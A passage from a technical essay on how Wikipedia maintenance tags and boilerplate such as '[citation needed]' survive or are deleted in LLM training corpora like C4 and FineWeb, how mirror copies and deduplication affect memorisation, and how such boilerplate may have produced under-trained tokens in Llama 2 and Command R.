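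The third experiment used larger models, each trained on the 100 biggest Wikipedias together. Both versions scored 0.25 on the reading test. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the filtered version scored slightly lower, 0.43 against 0.44.

The researchers conclude that filtered text generally matches or beats raw text, though most of the results are closer to a match. A match is still useful because it means a developer can discard a large part of some editions with little loss. It also fits the idea that a model learns almost nothing from the thousandth copy of a sentence pattern.

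A further test checked whether the filters had removed the right articles by training models on random samples of raw articles, equal in size to the filtered sets. The random samples did much worse, averaging 0.51 against 0.61 in Tier 1, but this result is harder to interpret. Tier 1 editions lose the least to the filters, so a random sample of the same size should contain most of the edition and score close to the raw text. In Ukrainian, a Tier 2 language, the random sample scored 0.43 and the raw text 0.85. A gap that wide suggests the samples differed in some other way, perhaps in how much text they held.

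In these tests, the researchers used only *encoder* models, which fill in hidden words and classify text but don't normally compose it, so the scores can't show whether a model trained on the raw Yorùbá pages would begin a document with "Reference". They had tried similar experiments with DeepSeek, which does write text, but its prediction errors on the Wikipedias were low within the first few hundred training steps. They took this as a sign that DeepSeek's developers had already trained it on Wikipedia.

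## Web crawls and the rule that deletes "[citation needed]" from C4

Crawled Wikipedia pages keep the dates and measurements that dump converters lose, but they also keep "[edit]", "[citation needed]" and most of the other residue as ordinary text. Because few braces remain, a developer who wants to remove the tags has to search for their wording.

The public code for C4 includes a rule that deletes "[citation needed]". C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a collection of English web text that Google researchers assembled to train the language model T5. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) started with text files from the April 2019 release of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. These files leave out the HTML markup, but the researchers found that most of the remaining text was menus, error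 messages, repeated passages and other material that isn't natural language, so they wrote simple rules to remove it. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, lists about 1.06 billion English pages without the cleaning and 365 million with it.

### The rules in order

The published descriptions of these rules differ. An early version of the paper gives a minimum of five sentences per page and three words per line, and doesn't mention citation markers. A revised version gives three sentences and five words, and adds that the researchers removed markers such as "[1]" and "[citation needed]". *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), an audit of C4, repeats the earlier figures and doesn't mention that the markers were removed.

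The code is a better guide. An update to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for C4* shows a full copy from TensorFlow's library of datasets, which Hugging Face names as the source of the code that built the corpus. The copy is of version 2.3.0, which may differ slightly from the version that produced T5's training text.

The program first discards any page with more than 190,000 characters of text, then goes through each remaining page line by line. A line in Common Crawl's text is usually a whole paragraph, a heading or a table cell, so a rule that deletes a line can delete several sentences.

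The program deletes citation markers from each line before it applies most of the other tests. The line must then end in a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or double quotation mark, and it fails if it ends in three dots. This test removes most of the text that MediaWiki adds, including "Jump to navigation", "v t e" and the rows of an infobox. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) points out that section headings also fail because they don't end in full stops. An article in C4 is therefore a run of paragraphs with nothing to show where each section begins.

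MediaWiki's "Retrieved from" line passes the punctuation test because the page's address is in quotation marks, so the line ends in an accepted mark. The five-word minimum removes it, because the address counts as one word and the line has only three. The three-word minimum in the early version of the paper would have kept it. Deduplication wouldn't have caught it either, because every page has a different address.

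Some of the remaining tests check for particular words. The program deletes any line that contains "javascript", to remove notices asking visitors to turn it on, so Wikipedia's article on JavaScript loses every paragraph that names the language. It also deletes lines that contain phrases such as "privacy policy" or "terms of use", which are common in website footers. It drops the whole page if it finds "lorem ipsum" or a word from a list of obscenities, so an article on a sexual or anatomical subject can disappear.

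Raffel and colleagues write that they removed any page with a curly bracket, because brackets are common in code and rare in prose. The program removes fewer pages than that, because it checks for brackets only in lines that have passed the punctuation and length tests. A stray line of template code such as `{{Infobox weapon` fails the punctuation test, so the program deletes that line and keeps the rest of the page. If a help page contains the sentence "Type {{Citation needed}} straight after the claim.", the program deletes the whole page, because that line passes both tests and contains a bracket. C4 should therefore contain very little template code, but it also lacks many of the pages that explain what the templates are for.

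C4 probably lost mathematics articles as well. Wikipedia's HTML includes a hidden copy of each formula in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and the copy begins with `{\displaystyle`. If Common Crawl's text files kept these copies, a single formula in an ordinary paragraph was enough to remove the article.

After the line tests, the program drops pages with fewer than three sentences, which would remove the near-empty articles that are a problem on some smaller Wikipedias. It then removes repeated text. The paper describes this step as keeping only one copy of any three-sentence span, but the code compares whole lines. When a line occurs on several pages, the program keeps it on only one, chosen using a number computed from each page's address, so the choice is effectively arbitrary.

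This step deals with stub notices, which pass the earlier tests because they are complete sentences. Each wording of the notice should survive on only one page. If another website has copied a paragraph from Wikipedia, C4 may keep that site's copy and drop the paragraph from the Wikipedia page. Because the citation markers are already gone, a paragraph with a "[citation needed]" tag counts as the same line as an otherwise identical copy without one.

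Last, the program drops pages that a language detector doesn't classify as English with at least 99 percent probability.

### Testing the deletion pattern

The program finds citation markers with this regular expression:

```
\[\d*\]|\[edit\]|\[citation needed\]
```

The upright bars separate three alternatives, and the backslashes mark the square brackets as literal characters. The first alternative matches square brackets around any number of digits, including none. The others match "[edit]" and "[citation needed]" exactly as written. According to a comment in the code, the purpose is to filter citations from Wikipedia pages "(among others)".

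The table gives the results of tracing the code by hand for some invented lines and for the Bogart example from Wikipedia's template documentation. Each line stands for a whole paragraph or heading, and the results assume the five-word minimum.

| Line on the page | What the cleaning leaves |
|---|---|
| Humphrey Bogart was an avid snooker player.[citation needed] | Humphrey Bogart was an avid snooker player. |
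| He learned the game in London.[12] | He learned the game in London. |
| Career in film[edit] | nothing |
| Some biographers[who?] doubt the whole story. | the same line, with "[who?]" |
| As of June 2023[update], the club had 40 members. | the same line, with "[update]" |
| His biographers dispute this part of the story.[clarification needed] | nothing |
| The club closed its doors in 1950. [citation needed] | nothing |
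| Editors write "[citation needed]" after such claims. | Editors write "" after such claims. |
| "We moved here in [1945] to write," she said. | "We moved here in to write," she said. |

The tags "[who?]", "[clarification needed]" and "[update]" don't match the pattern, so they stay in the corpus when they appear in the middle of a paragraph. When one comes at the end, its closing bracket makes the paragraph fail the punctuation test, and the program deletes the whole paragraph, including any well-sourced sentences before the tag.

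The line about the club closing has a space before the tag. The program trims spaces from the ends of a line before it deletes the tag, but not afterwards, so the line ends in a space and fails the same test. This doesn't affect Wikipedia's own tags, but people who type the tag by hand often put a space before it, and the program removes any paragraph of theirs that ends this way.

The last two examples show that the pattern can delete text that isn't a citation marker. It removes the tag from a sentence about the tag, and it removes a year that an editor has bracketed to clarify a quotation, because the year looks like a footnote number. The pattern also misses close variants, such as "[Citation needed]" with a capital letter, or the tag with a non-breaking space (which looks like an ordinary space) between its two words. It doesn't match equivalent tags in other languages, such as the French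 "[réf. nécessaire]".

### The claim without the doubt

C4 keeps the statement about Bogart but removes the editor's doubt about it. The same pattern removes footnote numbers, so the Bogart sentence now looks just like the one about London, which had a source. Raffel and colleagues group "[1]" and "[citation needed]" together as citation markers. The two look similar, but a footnote number points to a source the reader can check, whereas "[citation needed]" means that somebody looked for a source and didn't find one.

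When a tag comes at the end of a paragraph, deleting it also lets the claim into the corpus. Wikipedia paragraphs often end in a footnote number, and without the pattern these would all end in a square bracket and fail the punctuation test. C4 would then lose much of Wikipedia's best-sourced prose, so the rule is sensible for footnotes, but it keeps doubted claims in the same way. If the programmer had left "[citation needed]" out of the pattern, the test would have removed the tag and its paragraph together, as it does with "[clarification needed]".

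The pattern doesn't match "[dubious – discuss]", the usual text of the template for claims that an editor thinks are wrong. In the middle of a paragraph, the rule therefore deletes the request for a source but keeps this stronger objection. A model trained only on C4 should encounter "[who?]" and "[dubious – discuss]" occasionally and the standard form of "[citation needed]" almost never. If such a model often wrote the standard tag, it would probably have learned it from some other text. This prediction is based on the code and would need testing on a model trained only on C4.

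The number of claims that lost their tags is harder to estimate. The count of tagged articles dates from February 2019, two months before the crawl that C4 used, but Common Crawl fetches only part of the web, and the total also depends on how much of C4 comes from Wikipedia and its copies. The Allen Institute for AI distributes several variants of C4, including an uncleaned one that should still contain the tags. Every record includes the page's address, so a researcher could match the cleaned pages with the uncleaned ones and list each sentence that lost a tag. That list would not show whether keeping the tags would have changed what a model learned.

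### Extractors in later corpora

Many later corpora start from the raw HTML and use an extractor, commonly trafilatura, resiliparse or jusText, to separate the main text from the menus and footers. *ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes all three as hand-written rules about the page's structure and its *link density*, the share of the text that is in links. It adds that the extractors keep different parts of the same page.

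Rules of this kind work better on some residue than on others. A navigation box is almost all links, which is a good reason for an extractor to drop it. A "[citation needed]" tag is one short link inside a long paragraph of prose, so an extractor that evaluates the paragraph as a whole will probably keep the tag too. It might still have a separate rule that removes such tags, so its general method isn't enough to show whether they survive.

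Hugging Face used trafilatura to build FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl releases. In its report on the corpus, it describes the text files that C4 started from as a poor basis for training. It also tested a group of C4's filters and adopted all the ones it tested except the end-punctuation rule, so headings can survive in FineWeb, as can a paragraph that ends in "[who?]".

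The report doesn't state whether FineWeb adopted C4's deletion of citation markers. It easily could have, since the deletion is in the same cleaning function in C4's code as the filters FineWeb did adopt. Anyone can check by reading FineWeb's code or searching the corpus for the tag.

FineWeb also handles repeated text differently, removing duplicates within each crawl but not across crawls. The researchers first tried removing them across all the crawls together, but this hardly improved their models. One Wikipedia article can therefore appear in many versions from different years. If the tags survive extraction, a claim may have "[citation needed]" in one version and a reference, or nothing, in the next.

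DCLM, another large open corpus, uses resiliparse. According to Freeburg, its builders chose the program because it was eight times faster than trafilatura and gave equally good benchmark results. They also noted that it kept about 10 percent more text, some of it useful, such as section titles. On a wiki page, it could also keep the "[edit]" link beside a title. Freeburg does not mention wiki tags in describing the choice.

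NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC uses jusText, which Freeburg reports yielded 28.6 percent more high-quality tokens. NVIDIA's outline of the process lists extraction, language identification, Unicode repair and deduplication, but no separate step for wiki tags. The company's data-processing software includes a tool based on C4's rules. The tool's documentation page, *nemo_curator.stages.text.modifiers.string.c4*, describes a filter for phrases such as "terms of use" and "privacy policy", but does not mention deleting citation markers.

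The *Dataset Card* from Marin, an open project that develops language models, describes how the project converted a Wikipedia dump from HTML into Markdown, a simple text format, with a modified version of resiliparse. The program removes edit links by looking for `span.mw-editsection`, the label MediaWiki gives them in the HTML. It uses similar labels to remove navigation boxes and category lists, and also drops the references and the "External Links" section.

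Selecting text by its label avoids one of the problems with C4's pattern. An article that mentions "[edit]" in a sentence keeps the word, because only the real links have the label. The same method would work for "[citation needed]", which also has its own HTML element, but Marin's list doesn't include it. If the tags survive, Marin's text has the reverse of C4's problem, because it keeps "[citation needed]" but loses the list of references.

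Of the corpus descriptions covered here, only C4's lists "[citation needed]" as text to delete. A general rule may still remove the tags from the other corpora, so a developer who trains a model on one of them can't tell from its description whether the model will see the tags.

Yu and colleagues replace the hand-written rules with a language model of 0.6 billion parameters. The model receives all the visible text of a page, with the lines numbered. It first lists the lines that aren't main content, and then keeps, deletes, rewrites or edits the page. An edit can remove a string from inside a line, so the model could delete "[citation needed]" and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged. They trained it partly on the edits of a larger model, which they told to remove noise without adding, changing or reordering any words. In describing the method, they mention advertisements, spam and navigation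 as things to remove, but not maintenance tags.

They also tested C4's rules on 17.7 billion tokens of crawled text, and the rules kept 5.1 billion. At the smallest scale, a model trained on the filtered text did slightly better than one trained on the raw text, averaging 0.137 against 0.133 over 22 tasks, where guessing scores zero. At the largest scale, 2.8 billion parameters, the model trained on filtered text did clearly worse, with 0.241 against 0.280. This may be partly because it went through the smaller filtered corpus about eleven times. The text cleaned by their own model gave the best result at that scale, 0.318.

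Better scores are a good reason to switch to a learned cleaner, but its treatment of the tags would be harder to predict. Anyone can tell from C4's pattern that it deletes "[citation needed]" and leaves "[who?]". A researcher would have to run a learned cleaner on many tagged sentences and count what it removed, and the results might vary with the rest of the page. In MegaWika 2, Barham and colleagues recorded where tags stood, but none of these systems is described as doing so.

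## Copies of Wikipedia on other websites

A crawl can collect the same Wikipedia article many times because other websites republish it. Wikipedia's licence lets anyone do this if they credit the source. A *mirror* here means any website that republishes Wikipedia's text, whether the whole encyclopedia or only a few pages.

### One article on six websites

Wikipedia's "Citation needed" article appears on at least six other sites. The oldest copy, from October 2021, is in the Internet Archive, which stores old web pages. The April 2026 copy imitates Wikiwand, a commercial site that shows Wikipedia articles in its own layout. The other four are on obscure sites. The copies show what a crawler might collect, but they aren't reliable evidence of what Wikipedia's article contains today.

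| Copy | Text from around the article | Edit links | Pages with the tag | Claim about who created the template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | "From Wikipedia, the free encyclopedia", "Jump to navigation Jump to search" | joined to the headings | 350,000 (February 2019) | absent |
| December 2024 | addresses of image files | at the start of paragraphs | 539,000 (June 2023), with "[update]" | has "[citation needed]" |
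| January 2025 | none | none | 539,000 (June 2023), with "[update]" | has "[citation needed]" |
| December 2025 | "Jump to content", "Page protected with pending changes", "From Wikipedia, the free encyclopedia" | on separate lines | 604,000 (June 2025) | has a footnote |
| April 2026 | "From Wikipedia, the free encyclopedia", "Wikiwand AI" | none | 604,000 (June 2025) | has a footnote |
| June 2026 | the same as December 2025 | on separate lines | 604,000 (June 2025) | has a footnote |

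Some of these differences come from the date of the copy, some from the host's design and some from the program that extracted the text, and it isn't always possible to tell which. The January 2025 copy lacks section headings and the paragraphs about "[citation needed]" stickers and about placards at a 2010 rally. Either the host or the extraction program could have dropped them.

The December 2025 copy has a notice about pending changes, meaning that some edits to the article need approval before they appear. The notice is useful on Wikipedia but probably meaningless on a mirror, where readers can't edit the page. The June 2026 copy has the same notice, as well as a "[dead link]" tag that an editor has since added to one of the references, so newer copies don't necessarily contain less residue.

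A crawl that collected all six copies would contain three different counts of tagged pages. The oldest count was 32 months out of date when the Internet Archive saved the page, because Wikipedia's editors hadn't replaced it. A copy keeps the old number until its host replaces that version. The December 2024 copy still has the "[update]" link beside its count, but nobody is likely to revise the number on a mirror.

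The same applies to doubts about a claim. The two copies from around the start of 2025 still have the tag on the template's creator, so a model could learn from an editor's complaint years after another editor dealt with it.

Copying can also create residue that readers of the original Wikipedia page would not have seen. Capipedia, another organisation's wiki, has a page called *Template:Citation needed/doc* that reproduces the documentation for the tag. It includes the words "Template:Pp-semi-indef", the name of a template that marks a protected page. MediaWiki displays a template's name when the wiki doesn't have that template, so somebody probably copied the page's wikitext without copying all the templates it uses.

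### The scale of copying

In *Wikipedia Text Reuse* (2018), Alshomary, Völske and colleagues compared 4.2 million English Wikipedia articles with 591 million web pages, a tenth of a Common Crawl release. They reported 1.6 million cases of copying on 4,898 websites. Nearly all the sites showed advertisements, and the copied text usually made up more than 90 percent of a page's main content.

Each of the 1.6 million cases is a matching pair of passages, one on Wikipedia and one elsewhere. The researchers counted only about 15,000 web pages with any copied text, or about one in 40,000 of the pages searched. There are probably more cases than pages because one formulaic passage can match many articles. The page count is too low, since the first stage of the search found only about two-thirds of the known matches in a test, but it isn't evidence that mirrors make up much of the web.

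An older study found larger-scale copying on far fewer sites. According to *TWikiL* (2022), a paper about links to Wikipedia on Twitter, Ardi and Heidemann identified 136,000 pages with copied text on 40 sites in 2014. The two studies used different methods, but they suggest that a few sites copy thousands of pages each while many others copy a handful. The number of copies in a corpus may therefore depend heavily on whether the crawler visited the large mirrors.

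C4 may include one such mirror. Dodge and colleagues found that the 25 websites that supplied the most tokens to C4 include Wikipedia and a gateway to IPFS, a system for sharing files across many computers. *Putting Wikipedia Snapshots on IPFS*, an entry in Ecosyste.ms' index of free software, describes a project that began in May 2017, two years before the crawl that C4 used. Some of the gateway's text could therefore be copies of Wikipedia articles, though the list gives only the total number of tokens from each site.

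In 2019, Wikipedia itself also had separate addresses for desktop and mobile pages, so a crawler could collect two copies of an article. Dodge and colleagues found that 53.6 percent of the sentences in the test portion of QNLI, a reading test built from Wikipedia, appear in C4, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. This shows how much Wikipedia text passed through C4's filters, but not how much came from mirrors.

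### How copies pass through the filters

OpenAI removed Wikipedia pages from WebText, the corpus it used to train GPT-2 in 2019. A filter that checks only a page's address would leave copies on other websites in the corpus. Searching for the word "Wikipedia" would also miss most copies, because Alshomary and colleagues found that 94 percent of the pages with copied text didn't contain it. Copies of the article about "[citation needed]" do contain the word, but only because the article is about a Wikipedia tag.

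The next defence is deduplication, which developers can apply to whole documents, paragraphs or sentences, according to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025). The simplest method computes a short code, or hash, from a document's entire text and deletes any later document with the same hash. It misses copies that differ by even one line. For example, the site with the June 2026 copy has a second version of the page with "(Redirected from Citation needed (Wikipedia))" under the title. That line would give the two versions different hashes even if the rest were identical.

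Comparing paragraphs works better, but it still misses copies from different dates. The six copies have three versions of the opening paragraph. The sentence about the stickers appears in five of the copies with the same wording, but its footnote number changes from 3 in 2021 to 5, 8 and 9 in later copies because editors added references earlier in the article. A program that looks for identical paragraphs would therefore find four different versions.

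C4's program would treat all five sentences as identical and keep only one, because it deletes footnote numbers before comparing lines. C4 still contains a lot of repetition. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found a 61-word sentence that occurs 61,036 times in C4. The sentence probably survived C4's own deduplication because the rest of the line differed from page to page.

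Lee and colleagues tried two ways to catch what simpler methods miss. The first finds any passage of at least 50 tokens that occurs in more than one document and removes the repeated text. It flagged 7.18 percent of the tokens in C4. The second uses MinHash, the method that Škorić and Palma used on South Slavic Wikipedias, to find documents that share much of their wording. If *s* is the share of five-token runs that two documents have in common, the chance that the program selects them for a closer comparison is

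$$P = 1-(1-s^{20})^{450}$$

The chance rises steeply with *s*, from less than 2 percent when *s* is 0.6 to about 30 percent at 0.7 and over 99 percent at 0.8. The program then deletes one of the documents only if a second measure, based on the number of edits needed to turn one into the other, is also above 0.8.

If two mirrors copy an article with 1,000 different five-token runs, and each adds menus and notices with 50 runs of its own, the pages share 1,000 of 1,100 runs, or 0.91, and the program will almost certainly select them. If the article is a stub with only 100 runs, the pages share 100 of 200, and the chance falls to about 0.04 percent. The program is therefore most likely to miss copies of short articles, where the added text makes up the largest share of the page. The first method could still remove the shared article text if it is at least 50 tokens long, but it would leave the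 menus behind.

### Lines that many different pages share

Wiki residue also accumulates without any copying of articles. A crawl with one copy each of a million different articles could contain "Jump to navigation" a million times. Line-level deduplication would keep just one, but document-level deduplication would leave them all because no two pages are alike. The 50-token method would usually leave them too, since the phrase is too short to match unless the text next to it is also repeated. Lee and colleagues ran into a similar limit with a corpus of single news sentences. About 90 percent of its entries were under 50 tokens, so the program could not match them even when they were identical.

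"[citation needed]" is even harder to remove by deduplication. It is on the same line as the sentence before it, which is usually different each time, so even line-level deduplication leaves it in place. To remove the tag, a developer needs a rule for that particular string, such as C4's, or a cleaner that can edit inside a line.

Quality filters may then increase the copies' share of the text. OpenAI filtered GPT-3's Common Crawl text partly by similarity to documents in other corpora, as Dodge and colleagues mention in a footnote. If such a filter uses Wikipedia as an example of good writing, a copied article should score about as well as the original. Filtering and deduplication reduced GPT-3's crawled text from 45 terabytes, compressed, to 570 gigabytes. Because so much text was removed, even a modest preference for encyclopedic writing could make mirrors a much larger share of the rest.

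That is an inference about how the filters work, and residue could either raise or lower a page's score. A filter trained on clean Wikipedia text might give a lower score to a page full of "[edit]" links, while one trained on crawled pages might score it higher because of them. A researcher could test this by scoring the same article with and without its residue.

### Repetition and verbatim output

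Copies matter because a model is much more likely to reproduce a passage that appears many times in its training data. Three studies from 2021 and 2022 showed this, using models that are very small by today's standards. Lee and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on C4 and found that over 1 percent of the tokens it generated without a prompt were in passages copied from the corpus. Models trained on deduplicated versions of C4 copied about a tenth as much.

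In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) counted how often 100-character passages occurred in the training text and in the models' output. On average, a passage with ten copies in the training text appeared in the output about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. The table applies this result to an invented line from a Wikipedia article, with the output for a single copy set to 1.

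| Copies in the training text | Output if it rose in proportion | Output at the rate Kandpal and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | about 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | about 1,000,000, if the same rate continued |

By this estimate, reducing ten copies to one would cut the output by a factor of 1,000, so even imperfect deduplication could help a good deal.

The figure for 100 copies is an extrapolation, and growth at that rate has to stop at some point. Kandpal and colleagues generated as much text as the training data contained and compared the models with a hypothetical one that only copies. The hypothetical model would write a line 100 times if the training data had 100 copies of it. If a real model wrote a single-copy line 0.0001 times on average, a millionfold increase would mean it also wrote the line with 100 copies 100 times. The models they tested wrote repeated passages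 much less often than the hypothetical one, so the true figure for 100 copies would be lower.

The effect also depends on training and on the prompt. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of passes through the training data roughly tripled the expected number of copied passages. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Lee and colleagues prompted models with the beginning of a passage from their training text and checked whether they reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, completed 33 percent of the passages after a 50-token prompt and 65 percent after a 450-token prompt. The sample deliberately included many repeated passages, so these rates do not apply to ordinary text.

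A model might reproduce a paragraph from a mirrored Wikipedia article only when the prompt contains enough of that article, so a test with short prompts could miss it.

### Why a short tag may behave differently

These results apply most directly to whole paragraphs. If a model was trained on many copies of the paragraph about the template's creator, it may reproduce the sentence along with the "[citation needed]" after it. The tag would then be part of a memorised passage, not evidence of whether the model had evaluated the claim.

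A model that writes "[citation needed]" after a new sentence has to have learned something about the kinds of sentences the tag follows, even if that is only their wording or topic. A memorised passage usually has one continuation, but the tag follows hundreds of thousands of different sentences. At 17 characters, the tag is also shorter than the passages that Kandpal and colleagues mostly used (100 characters) and the continuations that Carlini and colleagues tested (127 on average). Kandpal and colleagues found almost the same relationship at the different lengths they tried, which is some reason to expect it to hold at other lengths.

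The tag also occurs far more often than the passages in these studies. Passages in the main test by Carlini and colleagues occurred at most about 900 times in the training text, but more than 600,000 Wikipedia pages have the tag, before counting mirrors. Mirrors also copy the untagged sentences, which are the majority. Copying an article with one tagged sentence and fifty untagged ones adds one example of where the tag belongs and fifty of where it doesn't. The extra copies may help the model remember that article without making it more likely to use the tag elsewhere.

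Carlini and colleagues also found that a model can complete some passages without having memorised them. GPT-2, which had trained on a different corpus, completed about 6 percent of the passages when given the same prompts. Most of these were number sequences, repeated tokens or common phrases that a model could predict without having encountered the particular passage. Completing "[citation" with "needed]" is probably just as easy. A better measure would be how often a model opens the bracket itself, and after which sentences.

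### Grokipedia

Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk launched on 27 October 2025, makes copying harder to detect because it combines Wikipedia's text with a language model's revisions. For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected 883,858 of its articles within three days of the launch and compared them with Wikipedia. Triedman is a part-time contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, but the study was independent of it.

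They found that 56 percent of the articles had a notice crediting Wikipedia. To compare the text, they split each article into overlapping pieces of 250 tokens and used a small model to convert each piece into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The average cosine similarity to the matching Wikipedia article was 0.90 for articles with the notice and 0.77 for the others, where 1 is the highest possible score. A close paraphrase can also score highly, so 0.90 doesn't mean that 90 percent of the words were the same.

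Some passages were identical to Wikipedia's, even in articles without the notice. Grokipedia's article on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India doesn't credit Wikipedia, but it has the same opening sentences, including the error "Commissioned on 1996". The shared error is good evidence of copying, because two writers are unlikely to make it independently.

The same method could show whether maintenance tags were copied. Grokipedia doesn't run on MediaWiki, and its pages seem to come from Markdown, so its software probably doesn't add MediaWiki's "[edit]" links or "Retrieved from" lines. A "[citation needed]" tag could still have been copied with a sentence, as the error was. But Grok, the model that edits the articles, may have removed the tag or added a source. Grokipedia articles cite about twice as many sources as their Wikipedia counterparts, though Wikipedia's editors consider a larger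 share of those sources unreliable.

Triedman and Mantzarlis compared the articles' content and citations, and their similarity scores can't show what happened to the tags. They have published the articles they collected, so a researcher could search the Grokipedia versions for sentences that were tagged on Wikipedia at the time. The articles that credit Wikipedia also have public logs of Grok's edits, which Triedman and Mantzarlis weren't able to collect. Those logs might show whether Grok deleted a tag because it found a source or because it treated the tag as clutter.

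The notice is a new piece of repeated text at the foot of 496,058 Grokipedia articles, almost as many as the Wikipedia articles that had a "[citation needed]" tag in May 2024. Document-level deduplication would not remove it, just as it does not remove "Jump to navigation" from Wikipedia's pages.

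## Wiki boilerplate in the vocabularies of Llama 2 and Command R

A notice that appears on thousands of pages can affect a model's vocabulary before training starts. Developers first build a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, from a sample of text. A word that is common enough in the sample gets its own token, and it keeps that token even if the developers later remove the notice from the training data.

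Something like this probably happened with Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. A related problem affected Command R, which the Canadian company Cohere released in 2024, and the evidence for it is much better.

### How a tokenizer gets its vocabulary

Nearly all current language models use *byte-pair encoding*, as Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Data Mixture Inference*. The program that builds the vocabulary splits a sample of text into words, often at the spaces, and then splits the words into bytes, which are the first tokens (an unaccented letter is one byte). It counts every pair of neighbouring tokens, joins the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it occurs, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers chose, which was 32,000 tokens for Llama 2.

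Suppose that a tiny sample contains "edit" ten times, "red" four times and "it" three times. The first three steps are:

| Step | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + d | 14 | ed |
| 2 | i + t | 13 | it |
| 3 | ed + it | 10 | edit |

If the developers stop here, "edit" is one token and "red" is still two, "r" and "ed". The count of the most common pair can't rise from one step to the next, because any new pair includes the token the program just made. A long word therefore gets its own token only if it was common in the sample, and tokens made early were at least as common as those made later.

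Hayase and colleagues use this order to work out what the sample contained. Let $\alpha_i$ be the share of the sample that came from source $i$, and $c_i(p)$ the rate at which pair $p$ occurs in that source after the earlier steps. If the program joined pair $m$ next, then for every other pair $p$

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, c_i(m) \ge \sum_i \alpha_i\, c_i(p)$$

Each step adds many such inequalities, and the researchers look for the shares that come closest to satisfying them all. In one test, they mixed English Wikipedia with books, code, academic papers and other web pages. Judging by mean squared error, their estimates of each source's share were typically off by a little over one percentage point, compared with about 20 points for random guesses. The order of the tokens can therefore reveal roughly how much Wikipedia text a tokenizer's developers used, but not how much of it was boilerplate.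 The researchers infer that the sample for Llama had only languages written in the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets.

A tokenizer that splits text at spaces never merges tokens across words, so it can't make "citation needed" a single token, however often the tag occurs. In Dutch, "media files" is one word, "mediabestanden", so a Dutch notice containing it can produce a recognizable token where the same notice in English would not.

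### Finding tokens that a model has barely learned

A model represents each token by an *embedding*, a list of numbers that training adjusts. *Glitch tokens* make a model behave erratically. According to *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026), they arise when a token is frequent enough in the tokenizer's training text to enter the vocabulary, but too rare in the model's training text to get a useful embedding. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that had its own token in GPT-2 and GPT-3.

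Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a way to find such tokens without knowing what a model was trained on. They start with the embeddings. Many models, including Llama 2, have one set for reading tokens and another for choosing the next token. In these models, the researchers look for tokens whose embeddings in the first set have unusually small values. Training often pulls all embeddings slightly towards zero, and a token that rarely appears gets few updates to counteract the pull. In models that use a single set for both jobs, the researchers look for tokens whose embeddings resemble those of entries known to be unused.

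An odd embedding only suggests that a token is under-trained, so they then prompt the model to repeat each suspect token. Repeating a word is about the easiest task for a language model, so if the model gives the token less than 1 percent probability, they count it as under-trained.

A model that fails the test cannot properly use the single token that stands for the whole word. It could still write "Mediabestanden" from several shorter tokens, just as the tokenizer in the example could write "red" from two.

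Land and Bartolo tested 639 tokens, about 2 percent of the vocabulary, in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and confirmed that 20 were under-trained. Each token has two embeddings of 4,096 numbers, so the 20 waste only about 164,000 of the model's nearly 7 billion parameters. They are interesting mainly as evidence of what text the developers trained the tokenizer on.

### "Mediabestanden" and "Portály"

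Two of the 20 are the Dutch "Mediabestanden" (media files) and the Czech "Portály" (portals). Land and Bartolo don't explain where either came from. The most likely explanation is that both words were in standard lines on Wikipedia pages, and that those lines were common in the tokenizer's sample but rare in Llama 2's training text. Some parts of this inference are better supported than others.

Both words must have been common in the tokenizer's sample, because they have their own tokens, but they were probably rare in the model's training text, because Llama 2 can't repeat them.

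A tokenizer treats "Mediabestanden" and "mediabestanden" as different strings, and neither Dutch nor Czech normally capitalises common nouns in the middle of a sentence. The capitalised forms must therefore have occurred very often at the start of text such as headings, labels or notices. Ordinary prose about media files would mostly have used the lower-case form.

The link to Wikipedia is inferred from what the words mean. Wikimedia Nederland, the Dutch branch of the Wikimedia movement, uses "mediabestanden" in an educational brochure for the images, video and sound on Wikimedia Commons, the file library that the different Wikipedias share. The word would fit naturally in a line that sends an article's readers to Commons. On Wikipedia, a portal is a page that introduces a broad subject, and "Portály" would be a natural label for a row of links to such pages. But Dutch software manuals also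 mention media files, and many Czech websites are called portals. Counting the lines that begin with these words in Dutch and Czech articles from before Llama's release would be a much better test than relying on their meanings.

The tokenizer may also have been trained on more Dutch and Czech text than the model was. That could have contributed, but it doesn't explain why these words in particular failed. Common Dutch words would still occur many times in a corpus with less Dutch, while a word that occurs mostly in one kind of notice can almost disappear if the corpus leaves out those notices.

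It's less clear how the notices became rare. Meta may have deleted them while cleaning the training text. But Llama 2 uses the first Llama's tokenizer, so the notices could also have become rare because the mix of sources changed between the two models. Or the tokenizer's sample may have included rendered web pages, while more of the model's Wikipedia text came from dumps, and the tools that convert dumps to text often delete the templates that produce the notices. The vocabulary would look the same in each case.

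Whichever is right, a search of Llama 2's output for leftover wiki text would be unlikely to find these tokens, because the model hardly uses them even when asked to. The tokenizer's vocabulary can therefore contain leftovers that the model seldom or never writes.

### Command R's flag of England

Land and Bartolo found some odd tokens made of flag emoji in Command R's vocabulary and traced them to a conversion step in an open-source program for parsing Wikipedia. Both worked at Cohere, which probably made the tracing easier.

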